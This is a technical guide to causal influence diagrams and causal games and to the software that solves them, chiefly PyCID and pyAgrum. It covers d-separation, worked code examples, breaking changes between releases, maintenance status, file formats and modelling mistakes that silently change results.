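# Software for specifying and solving causal influence diagrams and causal games

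## What causal influence diagrams and causal games are, and what a program can compute from them

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for chance events, decisions and the decision maker's payoffs, and following the arrows between them never leads back to the same node. Decision analysts developed these diagrams in the 1970s as a compact alternative to the decision tree, which needs a separate branch for every combination of events and choices. A causal influence diagram is an influence diagram whose arrows stand for causal relations, and a causal game is a causal influence diagram with several decision makers. Programs such as the Python library PyCID take one of these graphs, usually with probabilities and payoffs attached, and compute what a rational agent would do, what it would gain from knowing more, or what would change if someone intervened from outside.

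For most of the diagrams' history, people used them to make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict how a machine-learning system will behave once trained to maximise some objective. For example, it analyses whether a grade predictor has an incentive to treat applicants differently by race, or whether a content recommender has an incentive to change its users' opinions. PyCID came out of the same line of research.

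### Nodes and arrows

*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the library, gives a small example in which a university uses a model to predict its applicants' grades. The diagram has three nodes. The application, *A*, is a chance node, conventionally drawn as a circle. The prediction, *P*, is a decision node, drawn as a square, and the prediction model is the agent that makes the decision. The prediction's accuracy, *Ac*, is a utility node, drawn as a diamond. Arrows run from *A* to *P*, from *A* to *Ac* and from *P* to *Ac*.

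An arrow's meaning depends on the type of node it points to. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node's probabilities or payoffs depend on the value of the node where the arrow starts. Accuracy has two incoming arrows because it depends on both the applicant and the prediction. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that the agent knows the value of the node where the arrow starts before it chooses. The arrow from *A* to *P* means that the predictor has the application before it makes a prediction, but a predictor that ignored every application would still fit the diagram.

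Leaving an arrow out of a diagram is also an assumption, often a stronger one than drawing it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Arrows run from sunshine to the measurements because sunshine affects them. Two other arrows from sunshine are absent, and adding either would describe a different training setup. There is no arrow to the AI's answer, because no instrument records sunshine, and none to the utility node, because the developers cannot check an answer about sunshine against the truth.

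### From a graph to a model with numbers

To compute numerical results, a program needs a parameterised model. This consists of the graph, a list of possible values for every node, and a conditional probability table for every node that is not a decision. The table gives the node's probabilities for each combination of values of its parents, which are the nodes with arrows into it. For the grade predictor, Fox and colleagues let the application be weak (0) or strong (1) with probability one half each, allow the predictions 0 and 1, and set accuracy to 1 if the prediction matches the application and to 0 otherwise. The application therefore also represents the applicant's true quality, a simplification that larger versions of the example drop.

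The decision node has a list of options but no probabilities, because the agent supplies those with a decision rule. The decision rule, written $\pi(p \mid a)$ in the example, gives the probability of each option for each thing the agent might observe, and it may put all the probability on one option. A policy is the agent's full set of decision rules, one for each decision, so if the agent makes only one decision, its policy is that single rule.

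Once the policy is fixed, nothing in the model remains open. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, write the probability of any complete assignment of values $\mathbf{v}$ as

$$\Pr{}^{\pi}(\mathbf{v}) = \prod_{V \notin \mathbf{D}} \Pr(v \mid \mathrm{pa}_V) \cdot \prod_{D \in \mathbf{D}} \pi_D(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D),$$

where $\mathbf{D}$ is the set of decisions and $\mathrm{pa}_V$ stands for the values of the parents of $V$. The first product runs over the tables that the modeller entered, the second over the decision rules. For the grade predictor the formula shrinks to $\Pr(a)\,\pi(p \mid a)\,\Pr(ac \mid a, p)$.

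The expected utility of a policy is the sum of the expected values of the agent's utility nodes under this distribution, and an optimal policy is one that makes the sum as large as possible. In the example the calculation fits on a line. Let $x$ be the probability that the predictor says 1 for a weak application and $y$ the probability that it says 1 for a strong one. Then

$$\mathrm{EU} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,y.$$

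A predictor that ignores the application has $x = y$ and scores 1/2, whatever value $x$ and $y$ share. One that inverts every application scores 0. The maximum score is 1, at $x = 0$, $y = 1$, where the predictor copies the application. PyCID returns this rule and value.

The product formula also defines a Bayesian network, which is a graph without cycles where each node has a probability table conditional on its parents and the product of the tables gives the joint probability of all the nodes. A decision rule is formally a conditional probability table too, so an influence diagram is a Bayesian network whose decision nodes have no tables until a policy supplies them.

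This matters for the software because programs for Bayesian networks are old, numerous and well tested. Any of them can evaluate a policy by taking the decision rules as tables and computing the expected value of the utility nodes. *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (Cooper, 1988) showed that exact or approximate algorithms for Bayesian networks, for which "belief networks" is an older name, can also solve the decision problem. PyCID's main classes inherit from those of pgmpy, a Python library for Bayesian networks that handles PyCID's probability calculations. *Influence Diagram and LIMIDS*, a documentation page for the Python library pyAgrum, introduces influence diagrams as a generalisation of Bayesian networks. In the decision-analysis program Hugin, a user turns a Bayesian network into an influence diagram by adding decision and utility nodes. Hugin also shows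 a table of numbers in each decision node, and the teaching text *Intro to Hugin with exercises* warns that these are an "initial policy" and not probabilities of events.

### Reading independence off the graph

Some facts about a model follow from its arrows alone, without any numbers. The d-separation test (the "d" is for "directional") finds them by checking whether some variables carry no information about others once a third set of variables is known. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a tutorial on a causality blog at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes the test as tracing a path along the edges from one variable to the other, ignoring which way the arrows point, and checking whether anything blocks it. What blocks the path depends on how the arrows meet at each intermediate node.

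The University of Washington's *D-separation* slides use a car as their example. The battery powers the radio and the ignition. The car starts if the ignition works and there is gas in the tank, and it moves only if it starts. This example includes all three ways arrows can meet at a variable.

- In a chain, such as battery → ignition → starts, information flows until someone observes the middle node. A flat battery makes it less likely that the car will start, but for a driver who already knows whether the ignition works, the state of the battery adds nothing.
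- In a fork, such as radio ← battery → ignition, a common cause links the two ends. A silent radio is evidence that the ignition will fail too, and it stops being evidence once the driver has tested the battery.
- In a collider, such as ignition → starts ← gas, the rule reverses. Ignition and gas have nothing to do with each other until the driver learns that the car will not start. After that, a working ignition points to an empty tank. Statisticians call this "explaining away". Observing a later effect of the collider, here that the car does not move, opens the path in the same way.

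A set of variables $Z$ d-separates $X$ from $Y$ if it blocks every path between them. It blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in $Z$, or a collider that is not in $Z$ and has no descendants in $Z$. The only path between the radio and the gas is radio ← battery → ignition → starts ← gas. The collider at "starts" blocks this path when nothing is known, so the two are independent, and they remain independent given the battery or the ignition. They become dependent given only that the car does not start, or does not move.

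Hammond and colleagues explain that the guarantee holds in only one direction. If $Z$ separates $X$ from $Y$ in the graph, the two are independent given $Z$ in every model with that graph. If $Z$ does not separate them, they are dependent given $Z$ in at least one such model, which may not be the user's model.

### What makes a diagram causal, and what makes it a game

D-separation concerns only whether observing some variables gives information about others, so the direction of an arrow is often arbitrary. A two-node network with an arrow from battery to radio can describe the same observations as one with the arrow reversed. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) calls such graphs Markov-equivalent and explains that they differ under interventions. Smashing the radio does not drain the battery, and only the first graph represents this correctly. In a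 causal Bayesian network, forcing a variable to a value overrides that variable's probability table and leaves the other tables unchanged.

An influence diagram need not be causal. Hammond and colleagues place ordinary influence diagrams between statistical and causal models, because a decision already works like an intervention (the agent sets its value) but the arrows among the other nodes may represent only correlation. A diagram is causal if every policy the agents might choose produces a causal Bayesian network. A program cannot check this from the graph alone, because it depends on how the world works. PyCID uses the same classes for causal and merely statistical diagrams, and Fox and colleagues tell users of statistical ones to avoid the methods that involve interventions. Counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened to this applicant with a different school, also require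 a structural model, in which every variable is an exact function of its parents and all randomness is in separate nodes without parents.

Going from one decision maker to several takes only a small change to the diagram. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) illustrates this with an example from deterrence. A state has strong or weak military capabilities, it sends its adversary an explicit or a vague threat, and the adversary attacks or does not. In a Bayesian network, all three are chance nodes. Turning the threat into a decision and adding a utility node for the state gives an influence diagram, but the modeller must still supply the probability of an attack for each combination of threat and capabilities. If the attack also becomes a decision, with a utility node for the adversary, the modeller instead supplies the adversary's payoffs (−1000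 for attacking a strong state, 1 for attacking a weak one), and the probability of an attack can be computed.

Each agent in a causal game has its own decisions, utility nodes and policy, but its expected utility depends on every agent's policy. A policy is therefore optimal only relative to the other agents' policies, so the solution to a game is an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Information links matter more than in single-agent diagrams because they show which agent knows what. Hammond and colleagues use the example of a job market in which a worker knows whether they are hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university, while the firm's automated hiring system sees only their education. A degree is worth having as a signal because there is no arrow from the worker's temperament to the hiring decision.

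Terms vary across the literature. PyCID uses the name MACID, for multi-agent causal influence diagram, for a causal game. Everitt and colleagues write "structure node" for chance node. Friedl and colleagues use "causal influence diagram" for the model including its numbers, while Fox and colleagues use it only for the graph without them.

### Questions for the graph and questions for the numbers

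Suppose the grade predictor also receives the typeface of the application form, which has an arrow into the prediction and no other arrows. The typeface can help only if it is not d-separated from accuracy, given the prediction and the application. Two paths connect the typeface to accuracy. Typeface → prediction → accuracy is a chain, and the known prediction blocks it. Typeface → prediction ← application → accuracy has a collider at the prediction, which is open because the prediction is known, but it also has a fork at the application, which is known and blocks the path. The typeface is therefore useless whatever the probabilities are. The application may be useful because it has a direct arrow into accuracy, which nothing can block.

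Fox and colleagues give a second set of parameters for the same three-node graph, in which the utility node copies the prediction with probability 0.7 and the application plays no part. The best policy is then to predict 1 every time, for an expected utility of 0.7, so the predictor loses nothing if it never reads an application. Everitt and colleagues say that a graph *admits* a property if at least one parameterised model on that graph has it. Provided the arrows are right, a graph can therefore rule a property out, but if it admits the property, the parameters are needed to tell whether a particular model has it. For an AI system that nobody has built yet, those parameters may not exist, which leaves only the graph to analyse.

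The Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* page lists methods of both kinds, and other programs cover parts of the same ground. From the graph alone, a user can ask a program:

- whether one set of variables can carry information about another, given a third;
- which variables the agent could have reason to observe, respond to or influence;
- which decisions in a game depend on which others, and which parts of the game one can solve separately.

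With a parameterised model, the user can also ask:

- how probable an event is under a given policy, with or without some observations;
- what expected utility a given policy earns for each agent;
- which policy is optimal for a single agent;
- how much utility an agent would gain from observing a variable, or from setting it;
- which sets of policies are equilibria of a game;
- how the outcome changes when someone outside the model forces a variable to a value.

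## The available programs and how to choose between them

PyCID covers everything on that list but has had no new release since September 2023. Several other programs are better maintained, but most of them handle only one decision maker. The choice depends mainly on whether the problem involves incentives or several agents, and on how much installation trouble the user will accept.

### From decision analysis to software

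Influence diagrams grew out of an attempt to computerise decision analysis. In 1976 Allen Miller, Miley Merkhofer, Ronald Howard, James Matheson and Thomas Rice of the Stanford Research Institute wrote the report *Development of Automated Aids for Decision Analysis*. Fox and colleagues cite this report and Howard and Matheson's later paper *Influence Diagrams* (reprinted in *Decision Analysis* in 2005) as sources for the diagrams. Early users had to expand a diagram into a decision tree before solving it. In 1986 Ross Shachter published a method for solving the diagram directly, and commercial programs with graphical editors followed.

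Hugin came from Aalborg, Denmark, where university researchers had built a Bayesian network for diagnosing nerve and muscle diseases. Hugin Expert, founded in 1989, sells the program. Marek Druzdzel's group at the University of Pittsburgh released GeNIe in 1998. GeNIe is a Windows editor for diagrams. Its calculations run in a separate C++ library, SMILE, which programmers can also call from their own code. BayesFusion now sells both and offers free licences for academic use. Netica, from the Canadian company Norsys, also dates from the 1990s and has a free version for small models.

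Analytica's diagrams look like those of the other three programs, but it works differently. An Analytica diagram is a visual front end to a set of formulas, much as a spreadsheet is. The program handles uncertainty by drawing random samples and passing them through the formulas. It also allows feedback loops if they include a time lag, although the definition of an influence diagram rules out such loops. Max Henrion developed its predecessor, Demos, at Carnegie Mellon University and co-founded Lumina Decision Systems in 1991 to continue the work. Analytica runs on Windows under a commercial licence, with a free edition for models of up to 101 objects.

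All four programs are proprietary, so researchers cannot read or change the code. They are designed for people who want to make a decision, and none has functions for testing an agent's incentives or finding the equilibria of a game.

### Why PyCID's authors wrote a new library

By 2021 Python had several libraries for Bayesian networks, of which pgmpy was perhaps the most prominent, but Fox and colleagues found that none of these specifically supported influence diagrams. They found two Python packages that did, pyAgrum and PySMILE. Both are wrappers that let Python code call a C++ library. Fox and colleagues objected that they were hard to install and that mixing languages made them hard to maintain. Neither package handled causal influence diagrams or diagrams with several agents.

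PyCID is written in Python and released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. Besides pgmpy, it uses NetworkX, a general network library, for its graph functions. Fox and colleagues extended pgmpy's Bayesian network class to create a class for causal Bayesian networks, which can also compute the effects of interventions. The classes for single-agent diagrams and games inherit from this class, so anything a user can do with a causal Bayesian network also works on a game once every decision has a decision rule.

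The other parts of the library are designed for researchers. One module tests for incentives, and another generates random diagrams of a given size and density. Fox and colleagues recommend using these random diagrams to estimate the average properties of graphs or to find a counterexample to a conjecture. The library also includes ready-made examples, and its tutorials run in a browser through Google Colab without any installation.

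Fox and colleagues planned four extensions:

- incentive tests for agents with more than one decision;
- support for structural causal models, and with it numerical measures of two further incentives;
- more equilibrium concepts;
- incentive tests for games.

They delivered much of the third in 2022, when version 0.8 added mixed equilibria. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / causalincentives/pycid issues and pull requests*, a copy of the project's public list of bugs and requests from about July 2024, still has open entries for structural models, the numerical measures and a value-of-information test in games. PyCID's documentation still describes its incentive analysis as applying to diagrams with a single decision.

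### Releases, and why published examples fail

PyCID's first public release came in March 2021, and the paper describes version 0.2.6 from the end of that month. Changes in two later releases stop older code from running, including much of the code in the paper.

Version 0.7.0, of December 2021, changed how users write the function that gives a node's value. In the paper, the accuracy node of the grade predictor has the function

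`Ac=lambda a, p: int(a == p)`

where the lower-case `a` and `p` stand for the values of the nodes `A` and `P`. Since 0.7.0 the names must match those of the parent nodes exactly, so the same line has to read

`Ac=lambda A, P: int(A == P)`

According to the developers' release notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid*, the old convention made models less intuitive to specify and the library's code more brittle.

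Version 0.8.0, of September 2022, replaced the functions that find equilibria. The old ones found only pure equilibria, in which no agent randomises. Some games have none. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so whichever player is losing always wants to switch. The new functions can also find mixed equilibria, in which agents choose at random with particular probabilities, for any number of agents. For this they call Gambit, an established program for solving games. The three old names and their replacements are:

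- `get_all_pure_ne`, for the Nash equilibria of a whole game, is now `get_ne`;
- `get_all_pure_ne_in_sg`, for those of one subgame, is now `get_ne_in_sg`;
- `get_all_pure_spe`, for the subgame perfect equilibria, is now `get_spe`.

Anyone who wants only pure equilibria, as before, selects the solver called `enumpure`.

The paper's Prisoner's Dilemma example therefore fails on the current version, both because it uses lower-case argument names and because it calls `get_all_pure_ne`. Neither change affects the paper's examples of incentive analysis, which use only the graph, with no functions for the nodes. The paper's text also refers to a module called `pycid.analyse`, which the package spells `analyze`. On the library's page at PyPI, the public Python package index, Fox and colleagues suggest that people with old code either change the case of the arguments or stay on version 0.2.8. Version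 0.2.8 is better for reproducing the 2021 paper line by line, but it lacks mixed equilibria, so 0.8.2 is better for new work.

### Trouble with newer versions of pgmpy

Because PyCID's classes inherit from pgmpy's, a change to pgmpy can break PyCID. This happened within months of PyCID's first release. piwheels' *pgmpy* lists 31 March 2021 as the release date of pgmpy 0.1.14, the same day PyCID 0.2.6 came out. In July the PyCID developers released version 0.2.8 to keep pgmpy at 0.1.13, because later versions were causing bugs.

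A second case involved d-separation, which most of the incentive tests rely on. According to the change log kept by Safety CLI, the pgmpy developers renamed the function that checks whether two variables are connected from `is_active_trail` to `is_dconnected`. A PyCID user then reported that a fairness tutorial failed because the diagram had no function called `is_dconnected`. This error is expected when PyCID uses the new name but the installed version of pgmpy still has the old one. The developers resolved the report, but it shows that pgmpy can be too old for PyCID as well as too new.

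PyCID has since fallen further behind pgmpy. Piwheels lists six pgmpy releases after PyCID's last one, including version 1.0.0 in March 2025. In the 2021 paper, PyCID inherits from pgmpy's `BayesianModel` class, whereas pgmpy's current examples use `DiscreteBayesianNetwork`. PyCID 0.8.2 came out a year and a half before pgmpy 1.0.0, so it wasn't designed for the current pgmpy.

PyCID is best installed in a virtual environment, a separate Python installation whose packages cannot interfere with those of other projects. If a plain installation fails, Python 3.9 with pgmpy 0.1.23 is a sensible first combination to try, because the developers uploaded PyCID 0.8.2 from Python 3.9 when 0.1.23 was the newest pgmpy. PyCID's stated requirement is Python 3.8 or greater, with no upper limit, so users of very recent Python versions get no warning that installation may fail.

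Gambit, which PyCID has depended on since version 0.8, may add to the difficulty because it is largely a C++ program. PyCID's authors had complained that the alternatives depended on compiled code in another language. In early 2024, one user reported being unable to install PyCID with Python's standard installer, and another reported that it failed to compute a Nash equilibrium in a game where the agents forget nothing. Both reports were still open in the Ecosyste.ms list that summer.

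### Is anyone still maintaining PyCID?

Version 0.8.2, released on 19 September 2023, was still the latest on PyPI in December 2026. Its release note lists only a correction to type annotations, which do not affect results. The last announced change that users would notice came in version 0.8.1, in October 2022, which sped up the conversion of games into game trees.

Ecosyste.ms, which collects data on open-source projects, recorded no changes to the code between September 2023 and August 2025. In the last year of that period, nobody proposed a change, and users opened three new reports. An automated health check in August 2025 gave the project 0 out of 10 for maintenance but found no known security vulnerabilities. Other GitHub users had made 17 copies of the repository, which is how a successor would normally begin, but none has replaced the original on PyPI, where the package's own label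 is "Alpha".

PyCID has always depended on a few people. Tom Everitt of DeepMind and James Fox of Oxford made about 70% of the 611 changes up to March 2023. It also has few users. Ecosyste.ms counted 41 downloads of PyCID from PyPI in a month in 2025, against about 157,000 for pgmpy, according to Ecosyste.ms' *pgmpy*. Download counts are a poor measure of the number of users, since automated systems download popular packages repeatedly, but a difference this large does mean that far fewer people could notice a bug in PyCID.

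Age alone is not a serious fault in a mathematical library. Code that gave correct answers in 2023 will still give them in the same environment, since the definition of a Nash equilibrium has not changed. But an inactive project has no one to fix the bugs that users find or to update the code when the packages it depends on change.

### pyAgrum, the actively maintained alternative

pyAgrum is the Python interface to aGrUM, a C++ library for graphical models. Ducamp, Gonzales and Wuillemin, in *aGrUM/pyAgrum* (2020), describe it as a framework for building both models and algorithms. Its developers work at Sorbonne University and Aix-Marseille University, and their copyright notice goes back to 2005. Users can choose between two open-source licences, the MIT licence and version 3 of the LGPL.

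Two of the 2021 objections to pyAgrum are now much weaker. Users with Python 3.11 or later do not have to compile any C++, because the current version, 3.4.0, comes as ready-built files for Windows, Linux and macOS, each under 9 megabytes. The developers also release often despite maintaining code in two languages. PyPI's release feed lists 40 versions between October 2022 and January 2026, while PyCID had one in that period. pyAgrum has had a trivial breaking change of its own. Since version 2.0.0, released in March 2025, users must write `import pyagrum` in lower case, so older examples with a capital A fail on their first line.

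The third objection, about causal and multi-agent diagrams, still largely holds. pyAgrum's manual has a section on causality, but its causal models build on Bayesian networks, and its influence diagrams are a separate kind of object. The functions listed for influence diagrams don't include any for interventions or for assigning decisions to different agents.

pyAgrum offers more options than most programs for modelling memory. Textbook methods assume that an agent remembers everything it has seen and done. A limited-memory influence diagram drops that assumption, so the agent knows only the variables with information links into its current decision. This suits a team whose members cannot communicate, or a software agent that keeps no record of earlier steps. pyAgrum uses the same object for both kinds of diagram, and the user can switch on a "no forgetting" assumption in the solver. The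 user can therefore solve a model with and without the assumption, and the difference in expected utility is the value of the agent's memory.

### pgmpy, Gambit and optimisation tools

PyCID depends on pgmpy, which does not support influence diagrams itself. The types of model that pgmpy listed in December 2026 include Bayesian networks, dynamic Bayesian networks and structural equation models, but none with decision or utility nodes. It can compute interventional and counterfactual distributions, and it can learn a graph or its probabilities from data, which PyCID cannot do by itself. A user could estimate a model of the environment in pgmpy and then enter the results in PyCID or pyAgrum as the chance nodes of a decision problem. The latest version of pgmpy is 1.1.2, from April 2026, and it has the MIT licence.

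Gambit is an open-source program with a Python package, pygambit. It takes a game tree or a payoff table as input and computes equilibria by a range of methods. Users who already have a game in one of these forms gain little from drawing a causal game first. However, a game tree can be much larger than the corresponding diagram. A game with ten yes-or-no events and choices needs ten nodes in a diagram, plus those for utility, but its full tree has up to $2^{10} = 1024$ endings. The tree also does not show which variables affect which, so Gambit cannot use it to work out incentives or the effects of interventions.

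DecisionProgramming.jl is a package for the Julia language from researchers at Aalto University in Finland. It translates a single agent's influence diagram into a mixed-integer program (an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers) and passes that to a general-purpose solver. Users can then add conditions that an ordinary influence diagram cannot express, such as a budget that covers several decisions or a cap on the probability of a bad outcome. The package also works for agents with limited memory, but it has no functions for games or incentives.

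The table compares the three Python libraries.

| | PyCID | pyAgrum | pgmpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limited memory | Accepts such diagrams | Yes, with full memory as an option | No |
| Interventions | Yes, in diagrams and games | In Bayesian networks only | In Bayesian networks only |
| Incentive tests | Yes, for a single decision | No | No |
| Several agents | Yes | No | No |
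| Equilibria | Pure and mixed, through Gambit | No | No |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | MIT or LGPL 3 | MIT |
| Last release | 0.8.2, September 2023 | 3.4.0, 2026 | 1.1.2, April 2026 |

### Which program suits which job

PyCID is the natural choice for studying incentives and for games in which the causal structure matters, despite its age. It is the only program described here that combines incentive tests, equilibria and interventions in one model, and most published examples in this field use its conventions. If someone cannot install PyCID and needs only one incentive test on the graph, a competent programmer can rebuild it in an afternoon with pyAgrum or NetworkX. These tests consist of d-separation checks and searches for directed paths, and both libraries have functions for them.

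pyAgrum is the safer choice for finding a single agent's optimal policy, especially in code that must keep running for years. It is also useful for checking PyCID's results. Entering the same single-agent model in both programs and comparing the best expected utilities takes little time, and a disagreement would mean there is either a bug or a mistake in entering the model. The policies may differ even when both programs are right, because several policies can be equally good.

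People who do not program, or who want to build a model with a client or a class, are better off with Hugin, GeNIe or Netica, where they can draw the diagram and fill in the tables on screen. Analytica suits large models with many continuous quantities, which the other programs would have to divide into a limited number of values. DecisionProgramming.jl is for problems with budgets or risk limits, and Gambit is for games already written as a tree or a payoff table. For questions about cause and effect that involve no decision maker, pgmpy or pyAgrum's causal functions are enough.

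## Entering a model and checking it

A PyCID user enters a model in two steps, first the graph and then the numbers. In the example that Fox and colleagues give on the library's front page, a chance node *S* is −1 or 1 with equal probability, a decision *D* can also be −1 or 1, and the utility *U* is *S* times *D*. The agent sees *S* before it chooses. The graph takes one call:

```python
import pycid

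cid = pycid.CID(
    [('S', 'D'), ('S', 'U'), ('D', 'U')],
    decisions=['D'],
    utilities=['U'],
)
```

Each pair is an arrow, with the starting node first. PyCID collects the nodes from the arrows and treats each one as a chance node unless the user has listed it as a decision or a utility. A misspelt name in an arrow therefore creates an extra chance node, which is easy to spot in the picture that `cid.draw()` produces. Someone who only wants to test for d-separation or incentives can stop here.

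The second call adds the numbers:

```python
cid.add_cpds(
    S=pycid.discrete_uniform([-1, 1]),
    D=[-1, 1],
    U=lambda S, D: S * D,
)
```

The decision gets a plain list of options. *S* gets a ready-made distribution, and *U* gets a Python function whose arguments have the same names as its parents, as every version since 0.7 requires. The model is now complete except for the decision rule, which the solver supplies:

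```python
solution = cid.solve()
cid.add_cpds(solution['D'])
cid.expected_utility({})
```

The optimal rule is to choose *D* equal to *S*. The product is then always 1, so the expected utility is 1. An agent that ignored *S* would get 0 on average, and one that always chose the opposite of *S* would get −1.

### How PyCID turns a function into a table

The probability calculations need a table for every node, so PyCID converts each function into one. It runs the function once for every combination of the parents' values and records the results. For *U* there are four combinations and two possible results:

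| | S = −1, D = −1 | S = −1, D = 1 | S = 1, D = −1 | S = 1, D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| U = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every entry is 0 or 1 because the function is deterministic. A function can also return a distribution, as `noisy_copy` does in the second version of Fox and colleagues' grade predictor. If *U* copied *D* this way with probability 0.7, each column would hold 0.7 and 0.3. Users who already have the probabilities can enter the table directly as a pgmpy `TabularCPD`. In either case, the table grows quickly as a node gains parents.

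A function must list all of its node's parents as arguments, but it need not use them. With the noisy copy, *S* would still be an argument of the function for *U*, and the arrow from *S* to *U* would stay in the graph, even though *S* would not affect the result.

### The classes behind the calls

All of PyCID's models inherit from the class `CausalBayesianNetwork`, which stores the tables and each node's possible values in a dictionary, draws the graph, and computes probabilities and expected values. `MACIDBase` adds methods for handling decisions, such as computing each agent's expected utility, finding optimal decision rules, and testing which decisions depend on which. Users rarely call it directly and instead work with its two subclasses, `CID` for one agent and `MACID` for several.

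A `MACID` takes the same list of arrows as a `CID`, but the user also specifies which agent owns each decision and payoff, using two dictionaries such as `agent_decisions={1: ['D1'], 2: ['D2']}` and `agent_utilities={1: ['U1'], 2: ['U2']}`. In both classes, a utility node has no outgoing arrows. If a firm's profit also affects what it can invest next year, the profit therefore has to be a chance node, with a separate utility node that copies it.

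### The same model in pyAgrum

pyAgrum has a one-line notation for graphs in which an asterisk marks a decision and a dollar sign marks a utility. The same example becomes:

```python
import pyagrum as gum

diagram = gum.fastID("S->*D->$U<-S")
diagram.cpt("S")[:] = [0.5, 0.5]
diagram.utility("U")[{"S": 0, "D": 0}] = 1
diagram.utility("U")[{"S": 0, "D": 1}] = -1
diagram.utility("U")[{"S": 1, "D": 0}] = -1
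diagram.utility("U")[{"S": 1, "D": 1}] = 1
```

Here 0 and 1 are positions in each node's list of values, so 0 stands for −1. The utility node holds one payoff per combination instead of a probability distribution over payoffs, so a random payoff needs a separate chance node. The class `ShaferShenoyLIMIDInference` solves the model. Its `MEU()` method returns the mean and variance of the utility under the best policy, and these should be 1 and 0.

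When a user enters a diagram in the short notation, `fastID` fills every table with arbitrary numbers, so a user who forgets a table still gets an answer. pyAgrum's tutorial *Influence diagram* enters a diagram with two decisions this way, adds no numbers, and gets a best expected utility of 18.41. The only way to catch a forgotten table is to print all the tables before solving.

The tutorial's diagram also shows how pyAgrum handles memory. Each of its two decisions is made knowing the same chance event but not the other decision, and both affect one payoff. The solver first stops and reports that the diagram "is not solvable", because it optimises decisions one at a time and the best choice at each depends on the rule at the other. The tutorial then calls `addNoForgettingAssumption(["Decision1", "Decision2"])`, and the solver finishes. According to pyAgrum's *Inference for Influence Diagram*,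 the call gives each decision access to everything observed before it in the listed order, so it changes the problem as well as making it solvable. The change is harmless here because an agent that sees the chance event and knows its own rule can work out what it did earlier. If the decisions belonged to two colleagues who see different things and cannot talk, the same call would give the second one information that they do not have.

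PyCID has no switch to make agents remember earlier information automatically, so anything an agent remembers needs an arrow to every later decision where the agent might use it. Textbooks assume that agents remember, so a diagram copied from one into PyCID can lose observations without warning.

### Graphical editors and file formats

In GeNIe or Hugin, the user places nodes on a canvas, draws arrows between them and types numbers into each node's table. An arrow into a decision means the same as in the Python libraries. *Intro to Hugin with exercises* notes that the numbers in a column do not have to add up to one, because Hugin converts them to probabilities when it runs the model. This is convenient for entering counts, such as 30 and 10 for 0.75 and 0.25, but Hugin also accepts mistakes, so someone who types 0.8 and 0.3 by accident gets about 0.73 and 0.27.

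A small test model shows whether an unfamiliar program assumes that the agent remembers earlier observations. Let *S* be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let the agent choose −1 or 1 at each of two decisions. The first decision has an arrow from *S*, and the agent earns 4 for choosing 1 and nothing for choosing −1. The second has an arrow only from the first decision, and the agent earns *S* times its second choice. If the program assumes memory, the agent still knows *S* at the second decision and the best expected total is 5. If the program uses only the arrows, the best expected total is 4, because using the first choice to signal *S* would lose 2 on average and gain only 1. A program that requires the memory assumption may instead reject the model, as pyAgrum did with the tutorial's diagram.

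Moving a model between programs is harder than entering it. pyAgrum's developers recommend saving influence diagrams in their own formats, JGUM (text) or BGUM (binary), and also support the older BIFXML. GeNIe's format, XDSL, stores the positions and colours of nodes along with the structure and the numbers, according to CausalIQ, a Python project that can read it. Among the commercial programs, Hugin reads and writes NET files, GeNIe reads and writes both NET and DSC, and Netica reads DSC but cannot write it, according to Scutari's *foreign files utilities*, a manual page for the R package bnlearn. NET is thus the natural format for moving models between GeNIe and Hugin.

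That list concerns Bayesian networks, however, and decisions and payoffs may be lost in the same kind of transfer. Even for Bayesian networks, pyAgrum's *Input/Output Formats for Bayesian Networks* warns that NET files and GeNIe's older DSL files can lose part of a model. A good check after any transfer is to solve the model again and compare its expected utility with the original's. PyCID's documentation describes no file format for diagrams, so the script that builds a model also serves as its permanent record.

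### Mistakes that change the answer without an error message

The programs can check that a graph has no cycles and that every node has a table, but not that the model describes the right problem. A model with any of the mistakes below is still valid and solves normally.

Suppose the user of the first example forgets the arrow from *S* to *D*. PyCID still finds an optimal policy, but the agent now chooses without observing *S*, so both options are equally good and the expected utility drops from 1 to 0. The user can spot the mistake in the printed decision rule, which lists the observation next to each choice. The rule for *D* should have one line for *S* = −1 and another for *S* = 1. If it begins with empty braces, the agent observes nothing. In larger models, where several observations feed each decision, the user can add a doubtful link, solve the model again and compare the expected utilities.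 The link affects the best achievable result only if the expected utility changes, in which case the user has to find out what the agent really observes.

pyAgrum offers another check for the same mistake. Its solver follows a method from *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (2013), which converts a diagram into one that shows only the information needed for an optimal policy, and `reducedLIMID()` returns the converted diagram. If an observation that ought to matter has disappeared from it, an arrow somewhere between that observation and the payoff is probably missing.

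An arrow that stands only for a correlation is harder to detect, since many people draw such arrows on purpose. The makers of Analytica define an arrow as a sign that knowing one quantity would change beliefs about the other, which may or may not be causal. A diagram drawn by that definition can give badly wrong results when it includes a decision. Suppose a diary records snow on half the days, and its writer skis on exactly those days. A model with an arrow from skiing to snow, and probabilities taken from the diary, fits the data perfectly. If the writer values a snowy day at 1, the best policy in that model is to ski every day, for an expected utility of 1, but the true expected utility is one half whatever the writer does.

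The LessWrong post *causal inference diary skiing causes snow* describes an automatic search over graphs that produced this arrow from data of this kind. The writer then changed the data so that on 10% of days the activity was random instead of planned, and the search produced an almost correct graph. This suggests that, where data are available, the best check is to look at cases where something unrelated to the weather determined the activity. Without such data, the modeller can ask, for each arrow, what would happen if an outsider forced the first variable to a new value. PyCID's `expected_utility` accepts an intervention as an argument, so the modeller can show the model's prediction for that intervention to someone who knows the subject.

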